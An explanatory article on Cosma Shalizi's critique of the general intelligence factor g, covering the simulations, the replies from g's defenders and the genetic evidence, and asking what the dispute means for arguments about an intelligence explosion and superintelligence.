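# Cosma Shalizi's "g, a Statistical Myth" and the idea of intelligence as a single quantity in arguments about superintelligence

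## What is g, and why does Shalizi call it a statistical myth?

The general factor of intelligence, written g, is the single statistical factor that best summarises the positive correlations among people's scores on mental tests. Many psychologists think it also measures a general ability that each person has to some degree and that shows in everything from vocabulary to mental arithmetic. The statistician Cosma Shalizi attacked that interpretation in his October 2007 blog post *g, a Statistical Myth*, which discusses people and test scores but not AI risk.

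The essay comes up in debates about AI because some arguments about superintelligence (a system that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks that matter) treat intelligence as a single quantity that a machine could have much more of than any person. The best-known scientific candidate for such a quantity is g. But Krakauer (2026) observes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that AI researchers have argued over "general intelligence" in machines largely without reference to the psychologists' much older argument.

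### From correlations to factors

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely people's scores on one test are related to their scores on another. If the correlation is 1, either score determines the other exactly. If it is 0, a straight-line prediction of one score from the other is useless, and if it is negative, people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. Squaring the correlation between a test and another variable gives the share of the test's variance (the spread of its scores across people) that the variable accounts for.

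Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, reported in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) that children's results in different school subjects all correlated positively. Psychologists have since found the same with nearly every set of mental tests, and they call the pattern the positive manifold. Spearman explained it with one common cause. A pupil's result in a subject, he thought, was the sum of a general part and a part specific to that subject:

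score in subject i = wᵢ × g + sᵢ

If the scores and g are scaled to have variance 1, and the specific parts sᵢ are uncorrelated with g and with one another, then the weight wᵢ is the correlation between subject i and g, called the subject's loading. Any two subjects share only g, so their correlation must equal the product of their loadings. In Spearman's data, the loadings are 0.958 for classics and 0.750 for mathematics. Their product is 0.72, and the correlation he observed was 0.70.

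Data could refute this theory. If every correlation is a product of two loadings, then for any four subjects r₁₂ × r₃₄ must equal r₁₄ × r₃₂, because both sides multiply the same four loadings. Spearman's school data roughly satisfied these "tetrad equations". Shalizi (2016) recounts in *Factor Models*, a chapter of his statistics textbook, that data from larger and more varied batteries of tests violated them by more than sampling noise could explain. Some tests still correlated with each other after allowing for g.

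Psychologists responded by adding factors. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone set out an approach that used several at once in *The Vectors of Mind* (1934). Later researchers arranged them in a hierarchy, with tests at the bottom and broader abilities, such as verbal or spatial skill, above them. Because those abilities also correlate, the researchers put a single factor at the top, which is the modern g. Shalizi points out that this factor need not be an ability, even if the rest of the hierarchy is right. Even if verbal, spatial and problem-solving skill were wholly separate in the brain and in the genes, nutrition, illness and schooling could still raise or lower all three together. The top factor would then reflect the quality of a child's surroundings.

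His larger complaint is about how adding factors changed the method. Spearman stated a model in advance and checked whether the data fitted it, which is the logic of confirmatory factor analysis. Exploratory factor analysis searches the data for the few factors that best summarise the correlations. Shalizi teaches the exploratory kind and has nothing against it as a summary. In one of his classroom examples, two factors account for 83% of the variance in ten measurements of different car models. The leading factor rises with price, weight, length and horsepower and falls with gas mileage, so it amounts to the size of the car. When he tested whether two factors could account for the correlations among the measurements, the model did not fit the data. The two factors were still a decent summary, but they gave him no grounds for thinking that a hidden variable called "size" produces horsepower.

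### Why positive correlations are enough

Many studies measure g by the first principal component of a battery of tests, which is the weighted sum of test scores with the largest possible variance, for weights of a fixed overall size. The variance of any weighted sum is the total of wᵢ × wⱼ × rᵢⱼ over all pairs of tests, including each test paired with itself, where wᵢ is the weight on test i and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between tests i and j. If all the correlations are positive but the weights have mixed signs, making the negative weights positive turns every negative term into a positive one, so the variance goes up. The weights that maximize the variance therefore all have the same sign, and every test correlates positively with the first principal component.

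The general result is the Perron–Frobenius theorem. A square table of numbers with only positive entries has a unique largest eigenvalue (here, the variance of the best composite), and the matching eigenvector (the list of weights) has only positive entries. For hierarchical models, Shalizi cites a 2004 proof by Wim Krijnen that all-positive correlations also guarantee a single higher-order factor with positive loadings on the factors beneath it.

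If 11 tests all correlate with one another at 0.3, the best composite weights them equally, by symmetry. Each row of the correlation table adds up to 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4, which is the leading eigenvalue and so the variance of the first component. Each test has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 11 and the first component accounts for 4/11 of it, or 36%. The remaining 7 units divide equally among ten other components, at 0.7 each, so the first component is nearly six times as large as any other. With more tests of the same kind, its share falls towards 30%, the correlation assumed at the start. (A one-factor model leaves out the variance peculiar to each test and gives 30% even with 11 tests.) Krakauer puts the first component's usual share in human test batteries at 40–60%, while Shalizi puts g's typical share at about a third.

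Real correlations are not all equal, and the theorem does not determine how much of the variance the leading factor will explain. Shalizi therefore generated random correlations among five imaginary tests, drawing each uniformly between 0 and 1 and discarding any table that no real set of variables could have. The first table he kept had correlations from 0.002 to 0.823. He generated scores for 1,000 imaginary people from it, ran a standard factor analysis, and found that one factor explained 0.559 of the variance. Over 1,000 such tables, the mean share was 0.471, with a standard deviation of 0.079.

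When correlations are positive, the leading factor's share mostly reflects their average strength, as in the 11-test case. These figures are therefore less surprising than they first appear, since uniform draws between 0 and 1 average about 0.5. When Shalizi limited the correlations to between 0 and 0.5, the mean share dropped to 0.289. His point is that a large leading factor carries little information beyond the correlations that went into it. However, the random tables do not look as if a single common cause produced them. The first failed a test of the one-factor model, with a p-value near 4 × 10⁻²¹⁹. A defender of g could reply that Shalizi's argument does not carry over to data that pass such a test.

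### Thomson's dice and Shalizi's 2,766 abilities

Data with no common cause can also pass Spearman's criterion for a general factor. Godfrey Thomson showed this with dice in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916). His ten "tests" were overlapping sets drawn from 145 dice, and one throw of all 145 gave one imaginary boy's scores. Of these dice, 109 counted towards a single test each, and the other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five. Thomson and his students threw 5,220 dice in all, enough to score 36 imaginary boys, and the scores passed the criterion. In a closing note, Thomson acknowledged that he had arranged the overlaps by hand. He also warned readers against concluding that general ability was a fiction. He claimed only that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish a general factor from overlapping smaller ones.

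Shalizi's variant of this sampling model sets the overlaps at random. He took 11 tests, the number in one version of the widely used Wechsler adult scale, and a pool of 500 abilities that the tests could share. For each test he drew one random number between 1 and 500 for how many pool abilities it would use, and another for how many abilities it would have to itself. Test 1 got 478 abilities from the pool, chosen at random, and 28 of its own. Of the model's 2,766 abilities, only 3 were used in all 11 tests.

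He then simulated 1,000 people. Each received an independent random value for every ability, so strength in one ability didn't predict strength in another. Each test score was the sum of the abilities the test used, plus a little noise. When Shalizi ran the factor analysis, one factor described 47.8% of the variance, and every test had a positive loading on it, from 0.416 to 0.955. The test of whether one factor was enough gave a p-value of 0.709. This means that if a single factor had produced the scores, about 71% of samples would have fitted the model no better than this one did. By the usual standards, this was excellent evidence for a general factor, even though Shalizi had generated the scores without one.

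Shalizi repeated the whole simulation 1,000 times with fresh draws, and the share averaged 0.290, with a standard deviation of 0.066. The run he describes in detail was almost three standard deviations above that average, so 0.290 is the more representative figure.

Why does it work? The calculation that follows is an independent one, not Shalizi's, though it starts from a rule that Thomson derived for his dice. If two tests use nᵢ and nⱼ equally variable, independent abilities and have c of them in common, their correlation is c/√(nᵢnⱼ). In Shalizi's set-up a test that takes kᵢ abilities at random from a pool of 500 and another that takes kⱼ will have kᵢkⱼ/500 in common on average. Putting this in for c gives an expected correlation of

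[kᵢ/√(500nᵢ)] × [kⱼ/√(500nⱼ)]

That is a product of two numbers, one for each test, which is exactly the form that Spearman's theory requires. The expected loading of a test is therefore about k/√(500n). For test 1 this comes to 478/√(500 × 506) = 0.950, and Shalizi's software found 0.955. The other ten agree about as well:

| Test | Abilities from the pool (k) | Abilities in all (n) | k/√(500n) | Loading Shalizi found |
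|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 478 | 506 | 0.950 | 0.955 |
| 2 | 326 | 388 | 0.740 | 0.756 |
| 3 | 313 | 358 | 0.740 | 0.758 |
| 4 | 154 | 232 | 0.452 | 0.465 |
| 5 | 229 | 702 | 0.387 | 0.416 |
| 6 | 405 | 431 | 0.872 | 0.859 |
| 7 | 266 | 461 | 0.554 | 0.539 |
| 8 | 278 | 751 | 0.454 | 0.431 |
| 9 | 479 | 882 | 0.721 | 0.708 |
| 10 | 462 | 612 | 0.835 | 0.829 |
| 11 | 378 | 711 | 0.634 | 0.634 |

The factor's share of the variance is the mean of the squared loadings. The formula gives 0.477, close to the essay's 0.478. Averaged over all the values that k and n could have taken, the formula gives about 0.295, close to the 0.290 from the repeated runs. It also explains the high first result, since the 11 tests happened to use an average of 342 abilities from the pool, where 250 would be typical, and so overlapped more than usual.

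The same formula also gives the correlation between a test and the sum of all 500 pool abilities. So the factor does track something about the simulated people, their total over the pool, and it is fair to ask whether that total should be called general ability. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, thinks it should. He derives the same product of loadings. He also objects that Thomson's "bonds" (Thomson's later word for the small abilities) are general intelligence divided into pieces, since any bond can contribute to any test.

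The total cannot act as a single cause. In the simulation, the only way to raise it is to raise some of the 500 unconnected abilities, and each of those improves only the tests that use it. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate the distinction with thermometers and an economic index. Readings from a set of poor thermometers are correlated because one real quantity, temperature, causes them all. An economic index also summarises many correlated figures, but it does not make companies prosper. Spearman thought g was something like temperature, whereas in Thomson's model it is an index, and Tredoux's objection does not remove that difference.

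Van der Maas and colleagues propose their own index model, mutualism, in which separate abilities come to correlate because growth in one promotes growth in others, as may happen with vocabulary and reasoning in a child. Each ability has its own limit, and these limits are uncorrelated. If all the abilities promote one another's growth equally, the correlations are exactly those of a one-factor model with equal loadings.

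More data of the same sort would not separate these accounts. In *Factor Models*, Shalizi simulated a Thomson model 200 times, with 50 people each time, and the one-factor test rejected it about as often as it would reject a true one-factor model. He concludes that the test has "little or no power" against Thomson's alternative. He has since wondered whether geometry might distinguish the models when correlations cannot. In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a page of working notes he last updated in July 2025, he observes that with fewer factors than tests, people's expected scores must lie on a flat surface of few dimensions. He sees no such restriction when there are more abilities than tests, and offers this as an idea for somebody to work out.

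### Heritability and the making of tests

A common reply is that g must be real because it is heritable. Heritability is the share of a trait's variance, in a given population with a given range of environments, that is associated with genetic differences. As Shalizi explains in *Yet More on the Heritability and Malleability of IQ* (2007), genes almost completely control how many hands people have, yet the heritability of that number is close to zero because nearly all the variation comes from accidents and disease. High heritability also doesn't mean that changing the environment would have little effect on a trait.

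Shalizi's simpler argument against the reply itself is that sums of heritable things are heritable. Height in rich countries has a heritability of about 0.8, and the level of triglycerides (a fat) in the blood about 0.5. If the genetic parts of the two measurements are unrelated, their sum will have a heritability somewhere in between, even though the sum is meaningless. Likewise, if each ability in Thomson's model has a heritability of 0.5, the factor's heritability will be slightly lower. Heritability therefore doesn't prove that there is a single cause, but it isn't evidence against one either, since a real general ability could also be heritable.

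Shalizi also thinks that testers partly create the positive manifold. Psychologists validate a new intelligence test by showing that it correlates with established ones, and then cite the correlations among intelligence tests as support for g. In his first random table, for example, one of the five imaginary tests had a loading of only 0.279. Dropping it, as a test designer might, raised the factor's share of the variance from 0.559 to 0.679 without any change in the other four. He does not try to measure how much of the real manifold comes from such selection, and he accepts that nearly any battery of mental tests will show positive correlations.

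### What Shalizi concedes

Shalizi accepts that g can be defined and that it describes much of the correlation among tests. By "myth" he means the belief that g shows anything more than that the tests correlate. He compares factor analysis to a watch stopped at 12, which is no evidence either way about whether it is noon. So a single variable could still underlie almost all human mental performance. He doubts that one does, because neuroscience and cognitive psychology suggest to him that the mind is made of many specialised parts, but he covers that evidence in a few sentences and his simulations have no bearing on it.

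He also grants, for the sake of argument, that IQ helps predict college grades, salaries and arrests, though less well than many people say. But a score can predict these things without reflecting a common cause. He suggests that a score combining IQ, physical fitness and good looks would probably predict success in life even better, and nobody would think it measured a single thing inside a person.

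Shalizi does not offer Thomson's model as a serious account of how thought works, and he says himself that its main defect is that the general factor it produces is too clean. The simulated scores easily pass the test for a single factor, while real batteries such as the Wechsler fail it. In the essay, he guesses that drawing abilities from the pool less uniformly would bring the model closer to real data. His textbook chapter fixes the problem differently, by having the tests draw on several separate pools so that the scores imitate several factors. Still, nobody could work out from test scores which abilities go into which test, because the model has far more abilities than tests.

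## How have defenders of g replied?

The first public argument over Shalizi's essay took place during a row about race. In October 2007 James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, suggested in an interview that people "who have to deal with black employees" know that human beings are not all equal. On 19 October the political scientist Henry Farrell recommended the essay as timely in *Eternal Recurrence* (2007), a post on the academic group blog Crooked Timber. Two days later, in *Missing the g-spot* (2007), he complained that the commentator Andrew Sullivan had called the essay a "conventional left-liberal view" without answering its statistical arguments. He repeated the complaint in November in *still waiting …* (2007). Showing that g is real would not settle why average scores differ between groups, because a trait can be real and highly heritable within each group while the gap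 between groups comes from their environments.

The main objections to the essay appeared early, in the roughly 300 comments on the three posts. One reader of *Missing the g-spot* thought "myth" was too strong a word for an argument that some evidence is worthless. Another said that confirmatory methods could do more than exploratory ones. Under *Eternal Recurrence*, a commenter argued that all mental abilities run on one brain, and compared this to a faster processor speeding up both a drawing program and a word processor. A reader of *still waiting …* compared g to the economists' perfectly rational person, an abstraction that still predicts well. The economist John Quiggin, who also wrote for the blog, knew of no standard rebuttal and favoured giving one space. Shalizi joined the October discussion, but only to defend his earlier post on heritability.

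The fullest direct reply, *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* (2013), came more than five years later from the pseudonymous blogger Dalliard. He accuses Shalizi of three errors: blaming test designers for the positive manifold, ignoring the other evidence for g, and thinking that a trait with many parts cannot be a single trait. The economist Noah Smith, in *Nuthin' but a 'g' thang* (2013), took the arguments seriously but noted that most of Dalliard's blog tried to prove that black people are less intelligent than white people. No academic psychometrician appears to have published a point-by-point answer to Shalizi's essay, and Shalizi doesn't appear to have answered Dalliard. Psychologists gathered most of the evidence in the dispute for other reasons.

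### Tests that correlate against their makers' wishes

Shalizi wrote that intelligence tests correlate positively "because that's how we design tests". Dalliard argues that if this were true, test designers who ignored g or tried to avoid it should have ended up with many zero or negative correlations, and he gives several cases in which they did not.

The 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery was designed to measure nine broad abilities, and its developers regarded g as a statistical artefact. Yet all the correlations among its 29 subtests are positive, ranging from 0.046 to 0.728. When the psychologist John Carroll fitted a model with g and nine narrower factors, g accounted for 59% of the variance the tests shared, and a smaller share of their total variance. The Cognitive Assessment System's developers also rejected g, in favour of four separate processes. In a later confirmatory analysis, the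 battery's general factor was indistinguishable from that of the next Woodcock-Johnson edition.

Dalliard's strongest evidence is the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, whose participants took 42 tests from three batteries. All 861 correlations between pairs of tests were positive. Designers might choose tests that correlate within their own battery, but they could hardly have arranged this across three batteries that they had built separately. J. P. Guilford, who believed in as many as 160 abilities, reported in 1964 that up to a quarter of his correlations were indistinguishable from zero. But he had mostly tested university students, whose narrow range of ability shrinks correlations. A 1988 reanalysis corrected for such problems and found only positive correlations.

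This is strong evidence against Shalizi's remark about test design, and selection by testers can explain at most a small part of the positive correlations between tests. It does not affect his main argument, which takes those correlations as given and applies whatever their cause. Dalliard also overstates Shalizi's claim. He says that Shalizi "alleges" that there are intelligence tests that do not correlate with the standard ones, but in the passage Dalliard quotes, Shalizi only guesses that such a test could not gain acceptance, however much intelligence it required.

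Still, why should everything correlate? In the cars that Shalizi used to illustrate factor analysis, size comes at the expense of gas mileage, and a commenter under Dalliard's post found it remarkable that mental abilities show no such trade-offs. Smith offers an explanation that needs no general ability. Suppose that people can solve most simple problems with either of two unrelated abilities, X (picturing things, say) and Y (manipulating symbols), or with a mixture. If test m gives them the weights bₘ and cₘ, and test n the weights bₙ and cₙ, then

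covariance of m and n = bₘ × bₙ × variance of X + cₘ × cₙ × variance of Y

Covariance is correlation before rescaling, so it has the same sign. Having more of an ability rarely lowers a test score, so the weights are positive and so is the covariance. If one test has weights of 0.7 and 0.3, another has 0.3 and 0.7, X and Y have equal variance, and nothing else affects the scores, the two tests correlate at 0.72 even though they depend mainly on different abilities. Revealing the two abilities would require a whole set of tests that used only X or only Y, and designers who want variety are unlikely to produce one. Smith offers this as a conjecture, and the long failure to find such tests counts somewhat against it. But it shows how people could try to escape g and fail even if no single cause lay behind it.

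### The same g from different tests

Shalizi also wrote that, so far as he could tell, nobody had made a case for g except through invalid arguments from factor analysis. That was too sweeping because, as Dalliard points out, the psychologist Arthur Jensen had set out evidence from genetics, brain physiology, reaction times and practical prediction in *The g Factor* (1998). The important question is whether such evidence favours one cause over many.

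Some of the defenders' evidence comes from confirmatory factor analysis, which Shalizi prefers to exploratory factor analysis. Carroll and others specified models with g at the top before testing them, and found that they fitted the data. But Shalizi's simulated scores also passed a test for a single factor, so a good fit cannot settle whether there is a unitary g. Dalliard accepts that Thomson's sampling model and a unitary g can explain the observed correlations equally well, citing a 2009 revival of the model by David Bartholomew and colleagues.

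He puts more weight on a comparison of batteries. He argues that if g were only the sum of whatever abilities a battery happened to use, different batteries should almost always give different g factors. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues extracted a g factor from each of the three Minnesota batteries and found that the three factors were completely correlated. In *Still just 1 g* (2008), Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard repeated the comparison with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, which included many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. Correlations between the g factors were 0.95 or higher, except those involving a battery of four similar puzzles, which fell as low as 0.77. *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?* (2013) also reports strong correlations among the general factors of six children's tests.

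The finding is solid, at least for large and varied batteries, but Dalliard is wrong about what Shalizi's model implies. Suppose that each test in two batteries draws on a random selection of the same 500 abilities. Two tests from different batteries will then overlap just as two tests from the same battery do, so their expected correlation is again the product of their correlations with the total of all 500 abilities. A single factor behind both batteries would produce the same pattern, so a researcher who fitted one factor to each battery would find that the two factors correlated at about 1. (This calculation comes from neither author.) The factors would differ if the batteries drew on different parts of the pool, as a set of four similar puzzles might. Near-identical g factors do show that varied batteries measure the same thing, which makes g much less arbitrary than a sum of unrelated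 measurements, but they don't show whether that thing is a single cause or a total of many abilities.

Major (2010), in a master's dissertation titled *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*, built sets of two, four and eight tests from the Minnesota data. He concluded that general factors from small sets were too inaccurate for theoretical research, particularly when they were first principal components. He also cites a survey of research from 1994 to 2006 in which 27 of 55 exploratory analyses used the first principal component as g. Shalizi's complaint about old-fashioned methods therefore had some basis in published research.

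Dalliard also thinks the evidence on prediction would be very surprising if g were merely a by-product of many separate abilities. Dalliard describes a large British study that measured g at age 11 and compared it with results in 25 school subjects about five years later. g accounted for about 59% of the variance in mathematics and 18% in art and design. Verbal ability, once g was taken out, accounted for only 2.2% on average. Studies of US Air Force personnel also found that tests tailored to a speciality added little to what g already predicted.

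If school subjects draw on the abilities in Shalizi's pool in the way that tests do, g could predict school results without being a single ability. An exam that used a random selection of those abilities would follow the same product rule as the tests. For someone who already knew a pupil's total over the pool, one test score would not, on average, improve a prediction of the exam result. The simulated people would therefore show Dalliard's pattern, in which g has nearly all the predictive power. The British and American results are good reasons to use g for prediction, which Shalizi never ruled out, but they do not show what g consists of.

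### What the genetic evidence adds

Dalliard offers genetic evidence beyond the heritability of g, a point Shalizi had already answered. He reports that tests with higher g loadings tend to be more heritable, and that one analysis put the true correlation between loading and heritability at 1. He also quotes a 2004 review of twin research in which the genetic correlations between different abilities were close to 1. A genetic correlation measures how far the same genetic differences influence two traits, so a value of 1 would mean that the genes relevant to, say, spatial ability are equally relevant to memory.

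The link between loading and heritability can be interpreted another way. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, who believe in a causal g, describe good evidence in *More than "just 1 g"?* (2026) that the individual tests with the highest loadings tend to depend most on cultural knowledge, as vocabulary tests do. The psychologist Kees-Jan Kan has suggested that such tests are highly heritable because genes influence the surroundings in which people learn. For example, a child with a slight genetic advantage in reading may read more and so learn more words. In that case, high heritability would partly reflect schooling and books.

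Researchers can now also estimate genetic correlations from DNA. De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, used data on seven short tests from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, with between 11,263 and 331,679 people per test. All the genetic correlations were positive. They averaged 0.53, with a range from 0.135 to 0.869, whereas the scores themselves correlated at only 0.232 on average. So the tests share more genetically than their scores suggest, but much less than the review's "close to 1" would lead one to expect. (Single short tests are narrower than the abilities that twin researchers often compare, which may explain part of the gap.)

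De la Fuente and colleagues found that a single genetic factor accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variance across tasks. Its share was 95% for a task in which people alternate between numbers and letters in order, but only 9% for reaction time. The researchers also linked 30 regions of the genome to this factor and found 24 whose effects were inconsistent with acting through it. Three regions were on both lists, which they regard as probable false discoveries for g.

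The genetic factor may not be a single cause, and the researchers call their findings "insufficient for determining the causes of the positive manifold". Each genetic variant might affect only some abilities, with the sets overlapping, as in Thomson's model but with genes in place of dice. Or a variant might affect one ability that then helps others to grow. The sample was also limited to people of European ancestry in the United Kingdom. A follow-up, *Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* (2025), compared the same genetic factor with 20 other traits. Fifteen were associated with it, but for some of the 20, including educational attainment, the pattern also suggested more specific genetic links.

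The evidence from the brain is weaker. Dalliard cites small to moderate correlations between g and features such as brain size and the speed of nerve signals, and he acknowledges that nobody has a well-validated model of g in the brain.

### Height, pressure and traits with many parts

Finally, Dalliard argues that Shalizi confuses two levels of description, and that "sampling does not disprove g." Height is the sum of the lengths of many bones, yet people differ in height along one dimension, and natural selection can act on it. In the same way, he argues, g could be one dimension of difference between people even if no single thing in the brain corresponds to it.

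Shalizi concedes much of this. Dalliard also repeatedly treats Thomson's model as Shalizi's own theory of intelligence, although the essay disclaims it. A commenter called Macrobius objected to this under the post, calling the simulation a null hypothesis and Dalliard's attack on it a straw man.

Gas pressure illustrates Dalliard's point better than height does. The force on a piston of any size equals the pressure times the piston's area. Pressure comes from the impacts of an enormous number of molecules, none of which has a pressure of its own, but that doesn't make pressure a myth. An engineer can expect a boiler to burst without knowing about molecules.

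But physicists can derive pressure from the motion of molecules, and the derivation explains why one number is enough and when it won't be. Commenters on *Missing the g-spot* had already made a similar point about global temperature, which is also a statistical summary. They argued that a well-tested physical theory explains why that average is meaningful, and that g has no such theory behind it. Until it does, we can say only that g works as a summary for the tests and populations that psychologists have studied.

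Whether this matters depends on the purpose. A reader of Smith's post pointed out that someone choosing people to reach high shelves needs to know only their height, whereas someone choosing runners may care about leg length. Similarly, a school that sorts pupils by likely exam results needs only an overall measure, but anyone who wants to raise or build intelligence has to know which parts to change.

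### Accounts without a general ability

Several psychologists accept the manifold and try to explain it without a general ability. Thomson's model is the oldest such account, and Jensen, whom Dalliard quotes at length, raised several difficulties for it. Repeating digits forwards and backwards must share many elements, yet these tasks correlate less than vocabulary does with arranging patterned blocks. Brain damage can also destroy one ability and leave another intact, even if the two correlate highly in the population. Jensen argued that if they correlated because they shared parts, damage to one should harm the other. He preferred to compare them to two motors that run off one battery. Both slow down as the battery runs flat, but either can break alone. Smith found these arguments weak. The brain damage argument does depend on which parts are lost, since an injury to parts that only one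 ability uses would spare the other.

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, is more specific about the parts. In their account, every test draws on some processes specific to its material, such as words or shapes, and on general-purpose ones that control attention and hold information in mind. Tests correlate because they use overlapping sets of the general-purpose processes. These also act as bottlenecks, so a person who loses track of the rule in a puzzle cannot make up for it with excellent spatial skill. This would explain why abstract puzzles with hardly any content correlate so widely with other tests, which was another problem Jensen raised for Thomson's model. As in that model, g summarizes the overlap and does not cause anything.

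If mutualism is right that abilities start out uncorrelated and come to correlate by helping one another grow, the general factor should be weak in small children and strengthen as they develop. Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, estimated its strength in 5,200 people between the ages of 2.5 and 90. It rose only slightly up to about age 10, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests each age group took. Gignac concluded that the data failed to confirm mutualism, though he stressed the study's limitations. His youngest participants were two and a half, so he could not have detected whether abilities helped one another grow before that age. Dalliard's evidence that training one skill rarely improves others also poses a problem for mutualism.

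Following the same children over time should be a better test. Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that associative learning (linking pieces of information) and abstract reasoning reinforced each other's growth, as mutualism predicts. A comment on the study, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (2026), uses simulated reanalyses to dispute that conclusion.

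In *Beyond Structure and Change*, Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026) asked whether the pattern of differences between children also describes how each child changes. In one of their four studies, Greek schoolchildren took the same kinds of test in three successive years. The pattern of differences between children was highly stable, but the children who improved across the board in the first year were not the ones who did so in the second. In another study, of children aged 5 to 7 who were training their attention, abilities were much more loosely linked within a child over time than between children. The other two studies carry less weight because they relied partly on waves of data that the researchers generated with a model. A defender of g can reply that a stable difference between people need not drive their growth, but the results still count against picturing g as one quantity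 that rises as a child develops and lifts every ability with it.

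## Does the essay weaken arguments about superintelligence?

The best-known argument for superintelligence is more than forty years older than Shalizi's essay. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument a careful philosophical form, which runs roughly as follows:

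1. People will build an AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards, they will extend their methods and build one more intelligent than any human.
3. That AI will be better than people at designing AI, so it will be able to build a successor more intelligent than itself.
4. Each successor will be able to do the same, and the gains will not shrink along the way.
5. After enough rounds there will be an AI at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse.

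Chalmers adds that a disaster, or a decision to stop, could interrupt the process at any point.

Every step seems to need a single scale. Steps 1 and 2 rank whole systems as more or less intelligent. Step 3 assumes that skill at designing AI comes with intelligence. Step 4 compares the sizes of successive gains. The conclusion matters only if abilities in areas such as science and strategy have risen too. Chalmers admits that the argument makes no sense unless intelligence exists and we can compare it between systems. He mentions g as the reason many researchers accept this, and in a footnote he cites Shalizi for the view that g is a statistical artefact.

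### The objection that intelligence has many dimensions

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to picturing intelligence as something like loudness, a single level that can keep going up. He sees it as a mixture of many kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Kelly argues that such different minds can't be ranked on one scale, so he calls "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept". He also thinks every mind has to trade some abilities off against others, so no single machine will do everything better than people do.

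Philosophers have made similar objections. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, treat general intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Nobody can list and weight all these goals and environments without making arbitrary choices. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they argue, an equally plausible formula will give a very different result. They expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things but prone to errors that few people would make. They also point out that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless it is a single quantity.

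The most radical version appears in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, by Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025). They place AI researchers on a spectrum between "realists", who think intelligence is one universal capacity, and "pluralists", who think it is many capacities, each tied to its context. A desert ant, for example, finds its way home by tracking how far and in which direction it has walked. That works well on featureless ground but would fail in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A thorough pluralist concludes that ranking different kinds of minds by intelligence is meaningless. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists tend to worry about superintelligence, while pluralists worry more about harms in particular areas, such as biased software in criminal justice.

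None of these writers relies on Shalizi. Kelly argues from biology and engineering. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite older critics of IQ testing, Stephen Jay Gould and Howard Gardner. Oldenburg and colleagues mention the dispute over g in a footnote citing the psychometrician Denny Borsboom. The New Atlantis praised Kelly for exposing a "false reification", the mistake of treating intelligence as a thing. That is close to Shalizi's complaint about g, but it doesn't use his statistics. No prominent skeptic about superintelligence appears to have based an argument on his essay. Chalmers, who cites it, thinks we should take the possibility of an intelligence explosion very seriously.

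Kelly's conclusion also doesn't follow from his premise. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, answers him with an example from baseball. Playing center field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major league center fielder is far better than the post's author at all of them, and so is plainly the better player. By the same reasoning, the complaint about arbitrary formulas applies only when each system is better than the other at some task. If one system does better at every task, any formula that rewards doing better will rank it higher, whatever the weights.

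The definition of superintelligence refers only to the cognitive tasks that matter, so a machine could meet it however many dimensions intelligence has. A commenter under the Princeton post objected that we know what a center fielder has to do but have no comparable grasp of what makes up intelligence. But nobody needs a theory of intelligence to list tasks that matter, such as research, programming and military planning.

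Kelly's trade-offs are a better objection, since they would prevent one system from being best at everything. But a trade-off applies when resources are fixed. A laptop maker who cannot add weight may have to choose between battery life and speed, yet next year's laptop can have more of both. Kelly's prediction that a "do everything" mind would lose to specialised programs has not held up well, as general-purpose language models have taken over many tasks that once needed separate programs.

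### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The word "intelligence" can make three different claims sound like one:

- People differ in mental ability largely along one dimension.
- One mechanism produces all of a mind's abilities.
- Adding resources, such as computing power, can raise all of a system's important abilities.

In his essay, Shalizi argues against inferring a single mechanism from a single dimension of difference. The intelligence-explosion argument depends mainly on the claim about resources, which the essay does not discuss.

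That claim could be true even if there were no single mechanism. A university's departments may have little in common except a budget, but a bigger budget can improve them all. Similarly, more computing power could improve hundreds of unrelated skills in a machine. A single mechanism also wouldn't guarantee an explosion. If all human abilities depended on the speed of nerve signals, for instance, that speed might have a limit not far above that of the fastest brains. And if people differed along one dimension only because childhood illness harms every ability at once, curing the illness would bring everyone up to the level of the healthy but no further. So whether Shalizi is right about g doesn't settle whether an explosion could happen.

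The blogger Scott Alexander defended talk of general intelligence in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned the Bitter Lesson* (2023), arguing that intelligence only has to exist in the loose way that strength does. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs, so it is useful to call some people stronger than others, even though strength is not a single substance. The "bitter lesson" is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's phrase for a pattern in AI research, where general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten systems based on researchers' own ideas about thinking. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a reply to the writer Ted Chiang, likewise calls computing power the main "intelligence knob" we have.

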